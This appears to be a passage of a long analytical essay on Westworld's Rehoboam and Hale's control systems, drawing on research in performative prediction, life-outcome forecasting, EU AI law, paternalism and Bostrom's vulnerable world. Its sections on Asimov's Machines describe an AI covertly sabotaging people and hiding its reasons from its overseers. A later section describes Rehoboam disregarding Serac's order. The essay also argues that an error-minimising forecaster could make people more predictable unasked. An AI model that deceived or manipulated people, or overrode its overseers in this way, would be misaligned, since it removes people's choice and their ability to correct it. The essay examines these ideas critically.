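van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a medical version. A hospital wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy, because of its side effects. It builds a model of six-month survival and treats only the patients with the best outlook, who have slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients it would have helped. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model now separates the two groups even better than before. The case is hypothetical,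 though van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations in which such harm appeared without extreme assumptions about the treatment.

Falling accuracy can be a good sign, which makes forecasting systems harder to monitor. If doctors use a forecast of heart attacks to prevent them, many of the predicted heart attacks won't happen, and the model will look less accurate. Somebody could have used Caleb's file in this way, by offering him treatment and a better job. If that had worked, Rehoboam's forecast for him would have been wrong.

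If a company rewards its system purely for accuracy, the risks involved determine whether the kinder or the harmful forecast scores better. A common measure is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the example above, the average error is 0.09 for the forecast of 10% and 0.21 for the forecast of 30%, so the kinder forecast is also more accurate. But if the risk were 40% for men with jobs and 95% for men without, and employers used a cutoff of 50%, the errors would be 0.24 and about 0.05. The harmful forecast would then be much more accurate, because a nearly certain outcome is easier to predict than one with a probability close to 50%.

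Perdomo and colleagues demonstrate a similar effect with a biased coin whose odds depend partly on the forecast. In one version, the chance of heads is 70% plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 72.2% matches the resulting chance of heads. Yet a forecast of 75% has a slightly lower average error, although the chance of heads is then only 72.5%, because the higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. A machine built only to minimize its errors could therefore make people more predictable, as Serac wants, even if nobody asked it to.

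### Everyone's profile at once

In "Genre," Dolores and Caleb capture Liam, and she persuades him to hand over his private key to Rehoboam. Connells uses the key at Incite's headquarters and, on Dolores's instructions, sends every person in the world their own file. He explains the plan to Bernard by saying that the right information at the right time "is deadlier than any weapon." Caleb watches the results on a drug, also called genre, that makes him experience the day as a series of films. Violence breaks out around the world as people find out what Incite has been doing. Ash, one of Caleb's partners from Rico, is so angry about the files that she shoots Liam dead. The release comes in the fifth of the season's eight episodes, not at the end of the season, where Zarmsky places it.

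Until then, employers had seen the forecasts but the people they described had not, so those people had no chance to react. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it false. Caleb, for example, could read his file and never go near the pier again, or he could read it and lose hope. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, covers both forecasts that make themselves false and forecasts that make themselves true.

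In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) gives a surprisingly optimistic answer to Morgenstern. However people react to a forecast, the forecaster can efficiently find predictions that match the resulting outcomes. He builds on proofs from 1954, by Herbert Simon and others, that such predictions exist. But he also shows that a forecast can match outcomes perfectly in this sense yet explain none of the differences between people, even when a different forecast would have led to much better predictions.

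Perdomo's method wouldn't have helped Rehoboam on the day of the release. The method finds good forecasts by issuing some, seeing how people respond and adjusting. Rehoboam had prepared its files on the assumption that the subjects would never read them, and Dolores published them all at once, so Rehoboam had no chance to adjust them first.

Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories have a rule against forecasts steering the lives they describe. In the stories, the mathematician Hari Seldon uses an imaginary science called psychohistory to foresee the fall of a galactic empire and plan how to shorten the dark age that will follow. Britt lists its conditions in *Westworld Season 3 is just a lazier version of Isaac Asimov's Foundation*. The population must not know about psychohistory, the forecasts cover about three generations, and there must be billions of people. Seldon never claims to know what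 any particular person will do. Asimov based a plot on this limit, in which the Mule, a mutant who can control other people's emotions, wrecks Seldon's forecast.

Crowds are easier to predict than individuals because individual differences partly cancel out. If a million men each have a 30% risk of destitution, and their fates are independent, the number who become destitute will almost certainly be within about 1,500 of 300,000. Any one man's fate remains very hard to predict. A recession or a panic would also make the total harder to predict, because the men's fates would no longer be independent.

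Britt complains that Rehoboam tries to do far more than Seldon with far less data, since by his reckoning Serac has had less than 30 years and one planet to work with. But Rehoboam needs less data because it mostly predicts people who aren't free to do as they like, just as anyone can predict where a prisoner will be at noon without knowing much about him. By closing off most of Caleb's options, the system makes his future easier to predict than Seldon's methods would allow. This also makes the release more damaging, since people who know about the controls may start to resist them.

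### How predictable lives are

Real researchers do badly at the task that Britt finds implausible. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020, hundreds of them competed to predict six outcomes for American 15-year-olds and their families, using survey data from each child's birth to age nine. None of the entries was very accurate, and the best only modestly outperformed a simple formula with four variables that an expert had chosen.

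In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 484 outcomes from the same long-running survey. They had more than 15,000 pieces of information to choose from and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for doing no better than guessing the average for everyone. The median score was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model was no better than guessing the average.

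A few outcomes were much easier to predict, with scores of 0.62 for a teenager's height and 0.53 for household income. But most of the skill in predicting height came from two facts, the child's sex and height at age nine. Across all outcomes, the elaborate models typically beat a one-variable formula by only 0.01.

This is limited evidence about Incite. The survey covers a few thousand families and has no phone records, and Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods rather than the newest ones. Teenagers may also be harder to predict than adults. The median score was 0.11 for questions about parents alone and 0.02 for questions about the teenagers alone.

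Larger datasets and newer methods have helped, though less than one might expect. Life2vec, a 2023 model trained on records of about six million people in Denmark, treated a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words. It picked up useful signals about who would die. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) took an existing language model and trained it further on about 65,000 lives from a German survey. Given someone's history up to a random point, the model predicted the right kind of next event 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the best conventional method. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15% for that method.

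The gain in timing is large, but some events are easy to guess. For example, people who start military service nearly always finish it. When death was the next event, LifeSentence predicted it 29.8% of the time. When Liu and colleagues gave the model the next event and had it predict only the timing, it was wrong by 4.2 years on average. Rehoboam predicts Caleb's death to within a two-year window, a decade ahead, and gives the location.

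The best test of whether more data would solve the problem comes from the Netherlands. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), 147 researchers predicted which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some used a survey with about a thousand people in its training set, and others later used government records on about four million. Their models' F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1, combine the share of actual births a model finds with the share of its predicted births that happen. The best model scored 0.76 with the survey and 0.59 with the government records. Births were more common in the survey sample, which explains part of the gap, but the survey model was also more accurate when both models made predictions about the same people. Versions of life2vec and a language model scored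 0.57, slightly below an ordinary method based on decision trees.

The survey's main advantage was that it asked people whether they planned to have children. A formula using only the answers to that question scored 0.64, better than anything the researchers achieved with the government records. Incite has a transcript of what Caleb said at age eight, but nobody there seems to have asked him what he wants to do with his life.

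Sivak and colleagues also estimated how well a perfect model could do, given the luck involved in conceiving and carrying a child. They put the highest possible score for the survey between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. That leaves room for improvement, but more records alone wouldn't close the gap, because the gains became marginal after about 100,000 people.

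Caleb's forecast has another problem because suicide is rare. Suppose that 2 in every 1,000 people will die by suicide within a certain period, and that a system flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. These numbers are invented and assume a very good system. Among 100,000 people, it would correctly flag 180 and wrongly flag 4,990. Employers who refused to hire anyone flagged would turn away almost 28 people who would not have killed themselves for each one who would. Those refusals might also make some of the wrongly flagged people's lives bad enough that they do kill themselves.

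### Rules for scoring people

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan object to this whole way of making decisions. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then deciding what to do to that person based on the prediction. They examined eight real cases, including software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. They argue, among other things, that such predictions have poor accuracy, are difficult to contest and may not lead to good decisions even when they are correct. They found that their objections applied to all eight cases and that redesigning the software wouldn't easily remove them. They therefore want developers to show that a system is not harmful before anyone uses it.

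Employers and judges have to decide somehow, and human guesses about the future may be worse than an algorithm's. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) that an algorithm could have cut the number of defendants jailed before trial by up to 42% without any increase in crime. That is a serious argument for predicting near-term, specific outcomes, such as whether a defendant will turn up in court. It is a much weaker defense of Caleb's file, which covers a decade and affects decisions about work, marriage and children together.

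Much of what Incite does would be illegal in the European Union. Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned social scoring, the use of AI to rate people over time by their behavior or personality and then treat them badly because of the score. The ban applies if the treatment is out of proportion to what they did, or if it happens in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. An employer who rejects Caleb because his mother left him in a diner could fall under the ban on either ground. Since the same date, the Act has also banned AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that is already based on objective facts linking the person to a crime.

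Zarmsky comes to a similar conclusion from human rights law. She argues that Incite's practices violate the right to privacy because people haven't given informed consent and "saving humanity" is too vague to be a legitimate aim. She notes that nobody in the series mentions such laws, and suggests that they may not exist there. But according to Den of Geek, HBO's website for Incite explains a Privacy Act of 2039. Perhaps the law exists and Incite complies with it.

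European data protection law also addresses cases like Caleb's phone call by restricting fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an automated credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A company that produces scores therefore can't avoid the rule just by having another company act on them.

Ordinary hiring software is a harder case. The AI Act classes it as high-risk, so companies may use it if they meet certain duties, such as human oversight. A model that uses only someone's work history would probably not count as social scoring, since the data and the decision both concern work. But a long gap in employment would still raise the applicant's forecast risk, employers would reject the applicant, and the gap would get longer.

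## The argument for steering humanity for its own good

Engerraund Serac, who directs Rehoboam, thinks that keeping humanity alive justifies ruining careers like Caleb's. He and his brother, Jean Mi, were boys when a nuclear attack destroyed Paris. Firstpost lists the attack among a series of disasters that included riots, climate catastrophes and large-scale violence. The Daily Dot quotes Serac as saying that "Humankind was hurtling toward extinction" and needed a god to save it, so the brothers set out to build one. According to Den of Geek, he tells Maeve that human history had been chaos but that now "history has an author."

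### Serac's premises

Serac never sets out his argument step by step, but his speeches and actions add up to this:

1. Left unguided, humanity will destroy itself.
2. The system forecasts this reliably.
3. Steering people prevents it.
4. Survival outweighs freedom of choice.
5. So Serac may steer people in secret.

A small risk that never goes away is enough to support the claim that humanity will destroy itself, even if people aren't especially wicked. If the chance of a civilization-ending war is 1% a year, the chance of at least one such war is about 63% over a century and 95% over three. But this assumes that the yearly risk never falls, and it may fall because people react to disasters. Although Serac has seen a city destroyed, that is far from extinction, and the world still had enough people and wealth to build Rehoboam.

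Forecasting a collapse may also be easier than forecasting Caleb's death, because the system can use signs such as states arming and harvests failing without predicting what each person will do. But its record comes from people it was already steering, so its accuracy is weak evidence of what would happen without steering. Serac needs a forecast of that unsteered world, and nobody can check one while the machine is running. Rehoboam also has no past human extinctions to learn from.

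There is some evidence that steering works. The cities of season three look peaceful until Dolores arrives, and Serac can point out that the destruction of Paris has not been repeated, though that could be luck. According to Flicks' *Westworld episode 8 season 3 recap*, Bernard has concluded by the finale that Serac and his brother were only holding off the inevitable. Even a delay would be valuable, however. If the machine postponed the end by a century, billions of people would live out lives they would otherwise have lost.

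People who care a great deal about survival can still reject Rehoboam. Survival seems to outweigh freedom because dead people have no choices, but Serac can't offer certain survival in place of certain extinction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a steered life is worth 80% as much as a free one. If steering removes all risk of extinction, it is better only when that risk is above 20%. If the system also has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe of its own, through a breakdown or a cruel successor to Serac, the threshold rises to 28%. For someone who thinks a steered life is worth only half as much as a free one, the threshold with the same 10% chance is 55%.

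Secrecy has a practical defense, since violence broke out around the world when Dolores sent everyone their files, as Serac would have predicted. But those people had just discovered years of hidden control, so we can infer little from their anger about how they would have reacted if Incite had been open from the start.

Even if all four premises are true, they justify only as much steering as survival requires, and it is hard to see how advising Caleb not to marry helps prevent a nuclear war. Serac would also have to show that secrecy is necessary and that he is the right person to do the steering.

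### Paternalism and its neighbors

The obvious name for Serac's policy is paternalism, but it fits less of what he does than one might expect. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines the term in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. On his analysis, one person acts paternalistically toward another, by doing something or by leaving it undone, when three conditions hold:

- It interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
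- The other person has not consented.
- The first person does it only because they believe it will improve the other's welfare or in some way promote the other's interests, values or good.

Employers who reject Caleb because of his file arguably interfere with his liberty, and they don't have his consent. But they do it to protect their own money, and the rejection makes him easier for the system to predict. Caleb gets nothing from it, so it isn't paternalism and can't be defended as being for his own good.

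Paternalism toward Caleb could mean closing the pier where Rehoboam expects him to kill himself, or making him see a doctor. Even many critics of paternalism would allow some of this. Soft paternalists think the state may step in only to make sure that a person is acting voluntarily and knows the facts. John Stuart Mill's example was a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him go. Dworkin also mentions the argument that we would all agree in advance to brief interventions against suicide, because we know we are prone to depression. Incite has about ten years' warning of Caleb's predicted suicide and doesn't appear to do anything for him.

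The advice against marriage and children may instead be meant to spare a wife from losing her husband, or children from inheriting an illness. According to TV Tropes, Caleb's parent had paranoid schizophrenia, and the forecast draws on his family's medical history. Incite would then be protecting third parties, as a government does when it stops a factory from polluting the air. This is usually easier to justify than paternalism because the people at risk haven't agreed to the danger.

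Protecting third parties also describes Serac's larger project better than "for its own good" does. Humanity was destroying itself only in the sense that some people were killing others, as in the bombing of Paris. Preventing murder needs less justification than protecting people from their own choices, which helps Serac's case. But it only justifies interfering with people who are likely to attack somebody, and Rehoboam interferes with everyone.

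Nudging is milder than any of this. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the word for changes in how choices are presented that predictably affect behavior without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. A school cafeteria might put the fruit at eye level, or an employer might enroll its staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. A nudge is supposed to help people reach goals they already have. Caleb wants a better job, and Incite takes that option away, so it isn't nudging him either.

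Sunstein thinks officials who nudge the public should say so, and a nudge can still work when they do. In an experiment on end-of-life care that Dworkin describes, Loewenstein and colleagues told people that a default option was there because defaults usually work, and the default worked just as well. Dworkin also considers the view that a hidden nudge limits your autonomy if, on finding out about it, you would reject it and it would stop affecting your choices. In "Genre," the whole world finds out about Rehoboam, and many people violently reject it.

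Philosophers don't agree on what manipulation is, but roughly, it exploits influences that people wouldn't want to affect their decisions. Caleb turns out to have several false memories, which are a good example because people trust a false memory as they would any other.

Rule by experts differs from all of these because it concerns who decides, not whose good the decision serves. Serac claims power on the grounds that he and his machine know more than everyone else. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund gives a good short answer to such claims: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Your doctor may be right about your diet, but that doesn't entitle her to decide what you eat.

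Some people presumably do well under Rehoboam, which steers them into jobs that suit them, but they aren't free either on the account in Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997). Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, and you are dominated whenever someone has the power to interfere in your choices without having to answer to your interests. A slave whose kind master never gives an unwelcome order is still dominated, because the master could start giving such orders tomorrow. A government can be strong without dominating its citizens if they can contest what it does through elections, courts and so on. Nobody can contest Rehoboam's decisions, because hardly anyone knows about them.

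Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have replied that Pettit doesn't need a new conception of freedom to explain what is wrong with the kind master. They argue that the master is likely enough to interfere at some point that the slave is already less free in the ordinary sense. The disagreement matters less for Rehoboam, which interferes all the time. Serac could accept Pettit's argument and still answer that domination is better than extinction, but he would then have to admit that everybody loses freedom, including the people his machine treats well.

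### The outliers

Outliers, whom the show describes as "agitators you couldn't predict or control" (quoted in Doux Reviews, 2020), get the worst treatment under Rehoboam. Serac secretly imprisons them and tries to recondition them, which Gizmodo Australia (2020) describes as forcing their data to fit the machine's plan. The Daily Dot reports that the treatment rewrites their brains and works for only one person in ten. The facility keeps the rest frozen, and the system usually lists them as dead or missing.

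Jean Mi's detention is the easiest to justify. He has schizophrenia, and Serac caught him plotting to murder people he thought would sabotage the machine. An ordinary court might well detain him for that, but it would let him answer the accusation, and someone other than his brother would decide when to release him.

Jean Mi's intended victims include Liam Dempsey Sr. Serac cites the plot to Dempsey to justify confining his brother, but later kills Dempsey and makes it look like a plane crash. TV Obsessive suggests that Serac may be the sort of person he wants to remove from society. He confines his brother for planning to kill for Rehoboam, but he kills for it himself and remains in charge.

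Rehoboam selects outliers for being unpredictable, whether or not they are dangerous. On that basis, it would flag a man who gives away his fortune on a whim but miss one who beats his wife every Friday. If the aim were to protect people from violence, the second man would be the more urgent case.

Caleb learns in "Passed Pawn," the seventh episode of season three, that he was among the first patients to receive the treatment, as The Ringer recounts. The A.V. Club's *Secrets are revealed in an unrevealing way on Westworld* adds that after reprogramming him, the system had him hunt other outliers with his friend Francis. Caleb eventually shot Francis, and the system removed his memory of it.

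Serac's recorded message to Jean Mi presents reconditioning as medicine that will restore him and make him a better version of himself. Serac may believe this. But Dworkin's definition requires that he act *only* for his brother's good, and Serac also wants to stop his brother's data from spoiling the forecasts. The medical pretense is even weaker in Caleb's case, because he was sent out to kidnap other people for reconditioning.

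The patients' later approval would do little to justify the treatment. In his 1972 article "Paternalism," Dworkin compared paternalism to a parent's wager that the child will one day see the wisdom of the rules. But children who grow up and thank their parents have at least made up their own minds. Caleb doesn't complain about his reconditioning before "Passed Pawn" because he doesn't know it happened. If he had woken up grateful, that wouldn't have counted for much either, since the people who treated him could have put the gratitude there.

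### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Outside fiction, the philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the best-known case for something like Serac's fear. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

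Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball. They are hard to make because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but Bostrom imagines a world where a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass are enough. A government there could not keep this secret for long or confiscate all the glass. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be thousands of people.

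Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy civilization even if it badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or global economic output falling by more than half for over a decade. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it is true.

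He considers changing people's motives, which is roughly what Serac's reconditioning does, and finds it unpromising against weapons that anyone can make. Halving the number of would-be destroyers might lower the risk by only 5 or 10%, because a few of them may be enough to cause a catastrophe. A treatment that works one time in ten would lower it even less, so Serac's facility reduces the risk mainly by keeping people frozen.

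That leaves much stronger policing and global governance. In Bostrom's example, the High-tech Panopticon, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious activity, and officers step in when it finds some. At about $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output. Rehoboam similarly watches individuals, while Serac, as Doux Reviews puts it, bosses world leaders around like troublesome employees. Serac has therefore dealt with both weaknesses that Bostrom identifies in the present world order.

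Serac might also borrow Bostrom's point that a surveillance system takes years to build, whereas a dangerous discovery might spread within days. If a society waits for proof that it needs the system, it may not have time to build it.

But Bostrom's argument supports a much narrower power than Serac's. It is a case for being able to stop acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes, such as blowing up a city, not for managing people's jobs and marriages. The tags are also visible, and their wearers can talk to the officer watching them. To reduce the risk of tyranny, Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before such a system can operate. He warns that a world government with a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative, and he declines to say whether more surveillance would be desirable overall.

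Bostrom also discusses imprisoning people in advance. He thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Suppose that about 1% of Serac's outliers are real plotters, and that reconditioning works equally well on the guilty and the innocent. Out of a thousand outliers, ten would be plotters. Reconditioning would succeed on a hundred people, and 891 of the 900 in the freezers would never have attacked anybody. Bostrom is predicting what frightened people might accept, not recommending it, while Serac acts without asking whether anybody accepts it.

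In a reply titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), Robin Hanson doubted that the world is becoming more vulnerable and warned against relying too heavily on governance. David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) focuses on complexity rather than single inventions. As systems become more tightly connected and efficient, they lose the slack they need to absorb shocks. A world that depends on one machine for its order would be an extreme example, even if the machine worked well.

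The reply most relevant to the outliers is that repression makes enemies. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects to treating the people who want to destroy civilization as a fixed group, and proposes that totalitarian rule radicalizes a significant fraction of them. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He would rather limit totalitarian movements, and map out in advance which lines of research lead to dangerous technologies, than build more surveillance. He presents these proposals as additions to Bostrom's.

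A novel is weak evidence for a claim about real terrorists, though the idea is plausible. Its importance depends on how good the surveillance is. If the system stops 90% of attacks, repression would have to multiply the number of attackers by ten to cancel the benefit, or by a hundred if the system stops 99%. Serac's machine does badly on this measure. It edits Caleb's memory, shuts him out of ordinary work and leaves him with so little to lose that he joins Dolores. He then gets through Incite's security and destroys the machine.

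### Asimov's Machines

Isaac Asimov imagined a much gentler version of Serac's plan in his story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950). Four computers called the Machines run the economies of the world's four regions, and war and unemployment have disappeared. Then small errors turn up, including an oversupply of steel and a two-month delay on a canal in Mexico. Stephen Byerley, the World Coordinator, suspects sabotage by the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines, and wants to outlaw the group.

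Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, tells him not to bother. The Machines already account for people who ignore their advice. They make the errors deliberately, so that members of the Society lose their influence with as little other harm as possible. Asimov's robots must not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm. The Machines have extended this rule to humanity, and they reason that humanity would suffer without them. They don't explain any of this because the truth might hurt people's pride. Byerley finds the prospect horrible, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful because people can now avoid every conflict except the one with the Machines, which they have already lost.

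Asimov's Machines quietly arrange for people to lose good jobs, which is more or less what happens to Caleb. But Asimov leaves out almost everything else that is wrong with Serac's regime. The Machines don't freeze anyone, they have no owner who murders his partner, and they always mean well. Pettit's objection still applies, because nobody could stop them if they were wrong about what is good for people. Calvin trusts them because the laws of robotics are certain in Asimov's stories, but Serac has no such guarantee for Rehoboam.

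### Caleb's decision

In the finale, "Crisis Theory," Caleb breaks into Incite to upload a strategy for revolution that Solomon, Rehoboam's predecessor, devised. Maeve captures him. Serac tells him to ask Rehoboam where the strategy would lead, and Rehoboam predicts population collapse followed by the end of civilization. Recaps disagree about how soon. Westworld Wiki's *Crisis Theory* puts extinction in the "coming years," while TV Obsessive puts it within 125 years. Caleb is horrified, and Serac crushes the drive that holds the strategy.

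But Serac has also ordered a search of Dolores's memories, and the last one contains a program from Solomon that gives Caleb control of Rehoboam. Maeve turns on Serac. He freezes her with a control device, but she makes it overheat in his hand and kills his guards once she can move. Rehoboam then ignores Serac's order to call the police, and Caleb tells it to erase itself. According to TVLine's *Westworld Season 3 Finale Recap* (2020), he does this because Dolores gave him a choice and he thinks everyone else should have one.

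Caleb had some grounds for disregarding the forecast. It came from the machine he was trying to remove, through a man who took its instructions. It also described what would happen if he uploaded Solomon's strategy, which isn't quite the same as switching Rehoboam off. Still, he had no better forecast, and he acted while the city was burning. People who had lived under Rehoboam for years lost it in a moment, with no plan for what would replace it.

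He could have stopped the steering but kept Rehoboam for predicting epidemics and wars. He could also have published its findings and required several countries to agree before anyone used it. But he would then have held the same power as Serac, at least for a while, with no obvious institution to hand it to. Bostrom quotes a warning by Sanchez (2013) that a surveillance system is hard to dismantle and too powerful in the wrong hands. Erasing Rehoboam solves that problem permanently, but it also removes any chance of correcting a mistake.

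Maeve says Dolores picked Caleb for his capacity to choose. As a soldier training in a Delos park, he had talked his unit out of raping the hosts, including Dolores. This is a good reason to trust his character, but it doesn't give him authority over everyone else. He decides the future of billions of people without consulting them, much as Serac did. To his credit, unlike Serac, he uses this power once and then gives it up so that other people can make the later decisions.

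### Season four and Serac's forecast

About thirty years later, humanity is close to extinction. This seems to strongly support Serac's view, and a viewer who remembers Rehoboam's answer might reasonably wonder whether Caleb should have listened.

Serac, however, predicted a different disaster. He said that people would destroy themselves if left alone, whereas Hale uses a virus to put them under the hosts' control. When the season opens, about seven years after the riots, Caleb has a family and ordinary life has resumed. Seven years is too short a time to refute a forecast of collapse within 125 years, but people show no sign in that time of being about to destroy themselves. Hale could have attacked a peaceful society as easily as a violent one, so her success is almost no evidence about whether humanity would have survived without her.

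Rehoboam's poor record against hosts casts doubt even on a weaker defense of Serac, that the machine would have stopped Hale, perhaps by detecting the first infections. Even with Rehoboam fully working and a fortune to spend, Serac needed Maeve's help to catch Dolores, and he lost control of Rehoboam by searching Dolores's mind. The fact that things went badly after he lost vindicates him only if they would have gone better had he won.

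The final collapse also begins under much tighter control than Serac ever had. Hale has been able to make nearly everyone obey her for more than two decades when the host copy of William takes over her control system and orders people to kill each other. Bostrom's worry about a world order with a single point of failure fits these events much better than Serac's worry about people without a guide.

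## Human beings in loops run by hosts

Hale builds her order in stages, most of which she adds because the previous one could not control enough people. She starts with people who already hold power. Her hosts kill government officials and take their places. Maeve and Caleb learn this from the memory logs of a host posing as a California senator. The host copy of William, her enforcer, gets the owner of the Hoover Dam to hand over its huge server farm for free. But Hale has to build a new host for every person she replaces, so this method could never cover a whole population.

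Hale uses flies to infect everyone else. A laboratory beneath Delos's new park, which is set in the 1920s, holds a swarm that carries the engineered infection, which she calls a parasite. Guests catch it in the park and take it home. In an interview reported by GamesRadar+, Lisa Joy called the park "the ultimate place to start a plague from" because its visitors come from all over the world. When Caleb realizes that every guest will become a carrier, Hale says she prefers the term "host," according to Westworld Wiki's *Generation Loss*. She has been testing the system by making captives kill themselves.

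Hale's control works poorly on adults. In "Generation Loss," the fourth episode, she orders the infected Caleb to pick up a gun and aim it at Maeve. He does both, but then shoots William. He tells Hale he has something she doesn't, but a gunshot interrupts him before he can name it. He presumably means his love for his daughter, but that can't fully explain his resistance, because most of the people Hale conquered must have loved somebody too.

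Hale explains that adult brains "become more rigid, difficult to change," as The Escapist quotes her, while in children the parasite grew along with the mind. So she infected the children and waited for them to grow up. Caleb hears this 23 years after his death, as the 278th host copy of himself. The series skips the intervening years, which are the hardest part of the plan to believe, because many resistant parents must have seen something happen to their children. The host copies in government may have helped keep the parents quiet.

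A white tower in New York Harbor, about where the Statue of Liberty used to be, broadcasts the tone that carries the commands. Humans don't consciously hear it. When the copy of Caleb runs out into the street, Hale raises one finger and hundreds of people stop moving. When she lowers it, they carry on as if nothing had happened.

Hale can't script the daily routines of millions of people herself, so the last part of the system is a writer. Christina works at Olympiad Entertainment and believes that she invents background characters for video games. A man called Peter keeps phoning to say that her story is ruining his life, then jumps to his death in front of her. She later finds an old storyline of hers that matches what happened to him. In "Zhuangzi," the fifth episode, Teddy tells her that she controls the people around her. He gets her to try it on two lonely-looking women, who start talking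 to each other. She then uses the same power to send her suspicious boss home, and finds a map of the city behind a door she had never noticed. The map shows that she has written all of the city's residents.

Christina has been living under the same kind of filter as a host in the park, and she could not see the tower until Teddy helped her. She lives in a simulated New York, and what she writes there happens in the real one. The finale reveals that a pearl, the small ball that holds a host's mind, lies beneath the map in Hale's headquarters. TV Insider's *‘Westworld’ Delivers an Emotional, Mostly Satisfying Season 4 Finale (RECAP)* identifies the mind inside it as Dolores, who has been controlling the narratives. TV Obsessive (2022) explains that Christina's subconscious created Teddy to wake her up. She thought she had made Peter up, so it would be harsh to blame her for him.

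### A city for hosts to visit

Hosts visit New York as guests once visited Westworld. William dines with a wealthy couple he has ordered to believe they are his old friends. The husband says he had a little family money but got to the top through hard work. William replies that he can do whatever he likes to them, and points out that they don't even know his name.

The hosts may "use, not waste" the humans, a rule the guests didn't have. Gizmodo Australia doubts that this reflects superior morality, since nobody can rebuild a dead human overnight. Winter Is Coming's *Westworld review* (2022) highlights William's line about how much effort it takes to nurture humans. In the park, Delos could let a guest shoot Teddy every day because it could rebuild him.

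Hosts may kill outliers, the people who escape the tower's control. Serac froze his outliers or tried to recondition them, but Hale has turned hunting hers into a game. A host called Hope goes after one and leaves an apartment building full of bodies. When William arrives, she screams that she has won and deserves a higher reward.

### Code, forecasts and the tone

The series has now shown three ways of directing someone's life. Delos writes code into a host, Rehoboam grants or denies people opportunities based on its forecasts, and the tower compels people directly.

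| | Code in a host | Rehoboam's forecasts | The tower's tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the person notice? | Rarely, because filters and memory wipes hide it | They notice a rejection but not the reason, unless someone shows them their file | Only on becoming an outlier |
| Can they refuse? | Not unless someone changes the code or old memories return | They can ignore advice, but they can't make anyone hire them | No, apart from outliers and some infected adults |
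| Can they leave? | Not in a body with an explosive in its neck | Hardly, if every employer reads the same file | Only outliers can, usually with help from rebels |
| Who gains? | Delos and its guests | Serac, Incite and employers, and perhaps people whom it steers into jobs that suit them | Hale and the hosts who visit the cities |
| What happens when it fails? | A host gets stuck, or attacks someone | Serac locks up the unpredictable person; after everyone reads their file, riots break out | Hosts hunt the outlier; once William has the tower, people kill each other |

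The methods also differ in how they affect a person's wishes. Under Rehoboam, Caleb still wants a better job and knows he isn't getting one. Teddy's code gives him the guilt that keeps him near Dolores, so he doesn't object to staying. The tower can do either. William's dinner companion is proud of a career that Christina presumably wrote for him, and his storyline runs smoothly because he wants what it contains. But Hale makes a pianist play until he leaves bits of his fingers on the keys, and he may want very badly to stop.

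The tone is the most brutal of the three methods, but control by forecast is the hardest to prove. Every employer who turned Caleb down could give an innocent reason, and some would have believed it. Rehoboam left people frustrated, however, and that became dangerous when Dolores sent out the files. Hale has removed this danger among humans by removing the frustration, and her trouble comes from the hosts instead.

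### Reversed roles and revenge

In season four, hosts do to humans what Delos did to the hosts, which suggests an argument about the park. If the control is just as bad with the roles reversed, then the control itself was wrong, no matter who held it. Joy seems to have had something like this in mind when she said that "Nothing beats empathy quite like literalism."

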